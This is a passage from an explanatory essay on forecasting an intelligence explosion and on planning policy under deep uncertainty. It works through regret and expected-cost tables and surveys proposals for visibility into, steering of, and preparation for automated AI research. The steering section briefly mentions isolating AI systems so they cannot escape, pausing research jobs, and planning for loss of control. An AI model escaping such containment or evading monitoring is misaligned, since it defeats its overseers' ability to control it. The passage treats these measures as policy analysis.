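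Humility is therefore compatible with a forecast of 10% or 60%, but hard to reconcile with 99% or 0.1%. Anyone who gives such an extreme forecast must think a large group of informed people is almost certainly wrong, and would need a specific argument strong enough to outweigh their disagreement. Proof that some scarce input puts a low limit on research speed would justify a figure near zero. Repeated measurements showing that research kept speeding up on fixed hardware would support a very high figure, provided AI was already doing nearly all the research. Neither exists so far. But a wide range of reasonable views doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient one. Ord expects many government ministers to do this when experts tell them how uncertain the timing is.

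New evidence should narrow a forecast when it is reliable and the competing views predicted different results. Suppose a sound measurement has a 50% chance of showing a certain result if an explosion is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing that result would multiply the odds of an explosion by 5. But if there is a 30% chance that the measurement is faulty, and a faulty one shows the result half the time in either case, the result multiplies the odds by only about 2.3. This is one reason to give METR's November estimate less weight than if outsiders could check it. Several later forecasts rely on that estimate, so forecasters should also count it only once.

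A forecast can widen as time passes without the predicted event. The imaginary forecaster in the opening section gave transformative AI a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, with an 80% interval from 2028 to the late 2050s. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031 and the forecaster learns nothing else, they have to scale up the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they add up to 100%. The new 80% interval starts in about 2032 and ends after 2066, which makes it several years wider.

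Evidence can also narrow one part of a forecast and leave the rest broad. If a company automated nearly all its AI research in 2028, forecasters would know when that milestone was reached. But a forecaster who had been unsure whether r was above or below 1 would still be unsure, and would need months of measurements to narrow the range of outcomes for 2036 by much.

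## How to plan when the forecast is this uncertain

Someone who accepts a forecast that covers a wide range of dates for an intelligence explosion still has to decide what to do about it. In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes two mistakes he considers all too common in policy. One is to hear that experts find many dates credible and then plan for the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that outcome credible too.

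The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Waiting is sometimes sensible. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty years in advance. But Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are upon us. Governments will then have time only for crude, hurried responses, so a government that waits is in effect choosing one of those.

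A mayor who took the whole range of dates seriously would write an evacuation plan at once, in case the eruption came next year. The mayor would also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would be finished in time only if the eruption came later.

### Whether probabilities should guide policy

The textbook way to choose between plans is to multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and pick the plan with the lowest total. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Their case, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works here:

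- **Past cases.** An insurer can use the records of similar drivers, and the choice of records might change the estimate by about 20%. Nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI.
- **A reliable model.** Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. The risk from AI depends on technology and government, which nobody can model in that way.
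- **Personal judgment.** In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never announces less than 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which forecaster was better.

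They also argue, on political grounds, that a democratic government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that a number reasonable people can reject is a poor justification. They don't object to forecasts in research or business, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help with lower-stakes policy.

Their argument is weaker for an intelligence explosion than for extinction. The trillion-forecast problem arises only for probabilities below 1%, and much of the serious disagreement about an explosion by 2036 is over much higher probabilities. But the lack of comparable past cases is a problem for both.

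The main reply is that every choice implies some probability, so a minister who spends nothing on preparing for an explosion acts as if one were very unlikely. One reader commented on the essay that if the estimates are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, which is a reason to demand more evidence for a ban but doesn't justify spending nothing on measurement or medical defences.

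*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a forum post by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities can complement scenario planning and let people check who has predicted AI progress well. Such checks work better for frequent AI milestones than for a one-off event such as an intelligence explosion.

Another reader pointed out that neither side has a natural course of events to use as a baseline, since AI exists only because people develop it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact while ignoring what people might do about it, but an AI forecast of "30% by 2036" is little help in choosing between policies unless the forecaster says which policies it assumes.

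### Planning without an agreed probability

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have developed methods for people who can't agree on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes describe them in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The methods are meant for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. All three are in dispute for an intelligence explosion.

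Analysts look for the conditions under which each plan fails, rather than for the plan that does best under the most likely forecast. They list the available plans and the assumptions nobody can settle, then use computer models to work out how each plan would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those assumptions. When a promising plan does badly, they identify the conditions responsible and revise it. Often they add a signpost, a measurement that will prompt a change of course. They repeat this process until a plan does tolerably well across most of the combinations, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Planners have used such methods for water supply in the American West, where they can't agree on future rainfall.

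For AI, the combinations of assumptions might include an r above or below 1, full automation of AI research in 2028 or 2045, and new laws that take six months or three years to pass. A plan to legislate once an explosion has begun would fail if the law took two years to pass and the explosion took one. Analysts might then propose that Parliament or Congress instead pass a law now that takes effect only if AI progress reaches a stated speed.

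The method has limits. Nobody has tested a model of automated AI research against an intelligence explosion, whereas water engineers have checked theirs against decades of measurements. A plan can also look robust because the analysts left out the future in which it fails. People who agree on every calculation may still disagree about which losses are tolerable.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position without the modelling. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions prove wrong. Their central aim is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They describe three groups of measures as "no regret" policies:

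- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up technical expertise in government and requiring transparency from developers
- creating early warning systems, defences against known risks and protection for whistleblowers

A fourth group of measures, which includes encouraging competition and releasing open models that anyone can download, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Competition policy is fairly easy to reverse, but being ready to change course offers little protection after an open release, because the developer can't recall the copies.

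### A worked example

People can agree on a plan without agreeing on a probability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government has three options. It can do nothing, launch a crash programme of emergency spending and strict limits on AI research, or measure how far AI has automated AI research and prepare responses that certain results would trigger. The costs below are in arbitrary units and include the cost of the plan and the damage it fails to prevent.

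A plan's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best available plan for the same future. If an explosion happens, the best plan has a loss of 20 and doing nothing has a loss of 100, so doing nothing has a regret of 80.

| Plan | Cost with an explosion | Cost without one | Regret with an explosion | Regret without one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
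| Crash programme | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Measure and prepare | 40 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Measuring and preparing is never the best plan in hindsight, but it has the smallest maximum regret. Someone who refuses to assign any probabilities could choose it for that reason.

People who do give probabilities can compare expected costs. If p is the probability of an explosion, these are:

- do nothing: 100p
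- crash programme: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p
- measure and prepare: 40p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 35p

Measuring and preparing costs less than doing nothing when p is above 5/65 (about 8%), and less than the crash programme when p is below 25/45 (about 56%).

| Probability of an explosion | Do nothing | Crash programme | Measure and prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 29.5 | 6.75 |
| 20% | 20 | 28 | 12 |
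| 40% | 40 | 26 | 19 |
| 70% | 70 | 23 | 29.5 |

A sceptic who puts the chance of an explosion at 10% and a believer who puts it at 50% should therefore both choose the middle option. Without that option they would disagree, because the crash programme has a lower expected cost than doing nothing only when the chance is above about 27%. Adding the middle option does more to settle their disagreement than any evidence they are likely to see soon. A minister who accepts these costs and still does nothing is acting as if the chance of an explosion were below 8%.

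### What would overturn the result

The agreement depends on the costs, which are as uncertain as the probability. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the costs | Probabilities at which measuring and preparing is cheapest | Plan with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% to 56% | Measure and prepare |
| Prepared responses work less well, so the plan costs 60 with an explosion | 11% to 38% | Crash programme |
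| Measuring and preparing costs 15 more in both futures | None | Crash programme |
| An explosion costs ten times as much under every plan | 0.8% to 11% | Crash programme |
| The crash programme backfires and costs 50 with an explosion | Above 8% | Measure and prepare |

The tenfold increase matters most for the real debate because some researchers think an explosion could end in human extinction. If they are right about the stakes, and a crash programme would reduce the damage as much as the example assumes, the programme is the best plan for anyone who puts the chance of an explosion above 11%. The sceptic at 10% and the believer at 50% would then disagree again about which plan is best.

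Whether a crash programme would reduce the damage is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody knows even the direction of some effects, since strict control of AI might make catastrophe more likely. If the programme backfired as in the last row, it would be worse in both futures than measuring and preparing, so there would be no case for it however likely each future was.

A weakness of the smallest-regret rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its result. Suppose we add a complete ban on AI research, which costs 0 if an explosion would otherwise have happened and 200 if not. The largest regret from measuring and preparing then rises from 20 to 40, because the best possible cost with an explosion is now zero. The crash programme's largest regret is still 30, which is now the smallest of any option. The ban doesn't affect the expected-cost comparison unless p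 is above about 89%. For people willing to give even a rough range of probabilities, comparing expected costs across that range is the better guide.

The example also assumes that the government's choice doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. If the prepared responses included a way to slow AI research, they could lower p as well as the damage.

### Careers and long projects

Individuals face the same problem when they choose projects. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord thought transformative AI was too close for another book to be worth writing. He now finds that argument weaker. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to arrive in time. Ord accepts a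 one-in-five chance that he would regret writing the book, but regretting it wouldn't mean he had chosen badly.

The calculation assumes that a late book is worthless and an early one keeps its full value. A five-year project then has to be 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one to be the better choice, or 2.5 times for someone who puts the chance of arriving too late at 60%. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next, so a long project could meet either threshold.

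Another reason to favour quick work is that few people work on AI safety and governance now compared with the number Ord expects later, so an extra person can achieve more today. He says this advantage sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after taking everything into account.

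Ord's examples of long projects include Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance. He and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much a long project can grow, but they are successes picked in hindsight. Estimating the value of a typical new organisation or field would require counting the ones that failed.

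If advanced AI arrives late, different companies and politicians may be in charge. Ord therefore advises against tailoring plans closely to the current ones or compromising one's values to please them. He also recommends spending less time on daily AI news.

He advises governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival, and to give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks people who already work on the dangers of AI may be focusing too much on early arrival, to the point of betting on it. They don't each have to prepare for every date, as long as the group as a whole covers the range. One person can work on next year's safety tests while another spends a decade building an institution.

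### Visibility, steering and preparation

Chan and colleagues propose something close to the measure-and-prepare plan. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They set three priorities.

The first is visibility, since a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, who decides to give AI systems a larger role, and what incidents those systems cause. Independent auditors could test a system before the company uses it internally, and could work inside the company, as inspectors from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants.

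Reporting rules can backfire. At the workshop Toner and colleagues describe, some participants with government experience said AI companies were quite willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what gets shared, and might lock in a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. One option is for companies to give the government detailed, sensitive information and the public a more general report.

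Steering means controlling how fast and in what direction automated research proceeds. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider:

- allowing a company to continue only if it monitors its automated research well, or capping how much capabilities may rise in a given period
- working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs
- requiring companies to run some systems on isolated networks, so that the systems can't escape or leak
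- developing ways to check that companies and countries are keeping to an agreed pace
- using prizes, tax incentives or computing power to support safety research and treatments for neglected diseases

They also want countries to share information about incidents, run war games, and make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly scaling up automated research.

The remaining priority is to prepare society for the effects. Governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, and pay for better medical defences against engineered diseases. They could also give citizens' groups access to AI tools for detecting unlawful uses of AI by the state. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so Chan and colleagues say many of these preparations have to start now.

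Visibility into AI progress comes closest to being useful in every future. Good measurements would provide warning if an explosion were coming and support relaxing if it weren't. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency, early warning and better defences. Participants at the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and justified preparing now. This matches the pattern in the worked example, although people who accept an invitation to such a workshop probably take the subject more seriously than most. Their agreement was also limited, since the discussions produced no strong policy recommendations. Caps and pauses are much more divisive than measurement because they sacrifice more if no explosion is coming.

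### When precautions do harm

Any warning system will produce false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion, and an alarm would detect 90% of explosions but also go off in 20% of cases without one. It would go off 27% of the time, and only a third of those alarms would be genuine. After one or two false alarms, officials might ignore the next. Governments can reduce this danger by responding to an alarm in stages, beginning with closer inspection and other steps that are easy to reverse.

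Forecasters can also lose credibility without raising a formal alarm. Many people took *AI 2027* to be a firm prediction. Ord expects that if 2027 passes uneventfully, some will treat the idea of rapid AI progress as discredited, and that people who warned of danger could have less influence by the time it arrived.

Some policies that guard against one possible future would do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open models. It might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore delay access only briefly, and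 one discovery that made training much cheaper could make them ineffective. They would rather invest in protecting hospitals, schools and power grids from attacks, and in screening orders for synthetic DNA.

But this argument assumes that the gap stays small. Toner and colleagues warn that highly automated research could widen it, because a company might keep its best systems for its own use and improve them faster than anyone could copy them. If AI progress ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Defenders with only public models might then face attacks from much better ones. Limits on access could therefore be important during an intelligence explosion, even if they would be nearly useless under steady progress.

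Emergency powers can be abused. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Kapoor and Narayanan think a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They point to encryption, which the U.S. government once treated as a danger. The government restricted exports, proposed guaranteed access for itself to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

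A reversal took years in that case, and an explosion might not leave that long to correct a mistake in either direction. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the normal process works badly in the United States. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to improve their defences, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A plan based on resilience could therefore fail because nobody carries it out.

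Legislators could reduce the risk of abuse by writing emergency powers before anyone needs them. They could specify the measurement that activates a power, give it an expiry date, let courts review its use and apply it equally to every company. Because they would not yet know which company would be in the lead, they would find it harder to favor one than a government writing rules during a crisis would.

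### What governments and companies have adopted

By late 2026, the most visible progress had been on the first of Chan and colleagues' priorities, though much of it was voluntary. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California passed SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI, that September. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Chan and colleagues find that the current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must measure.

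SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies. Toner and colleagues consider this valuable because most older protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company could take alarming risks with automated research without breaking any law. They note that the EU's AI Act may not apply to systems companies use internally outside the EU.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication. Several companies' safety frameworks call for stronger precautions once AI can automate enough AI research. In 2026, OpenAI paused training after a serious incident, but it decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again.

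Progress on resilience has been slower. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called the American government's record underwhelming. They said they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support.
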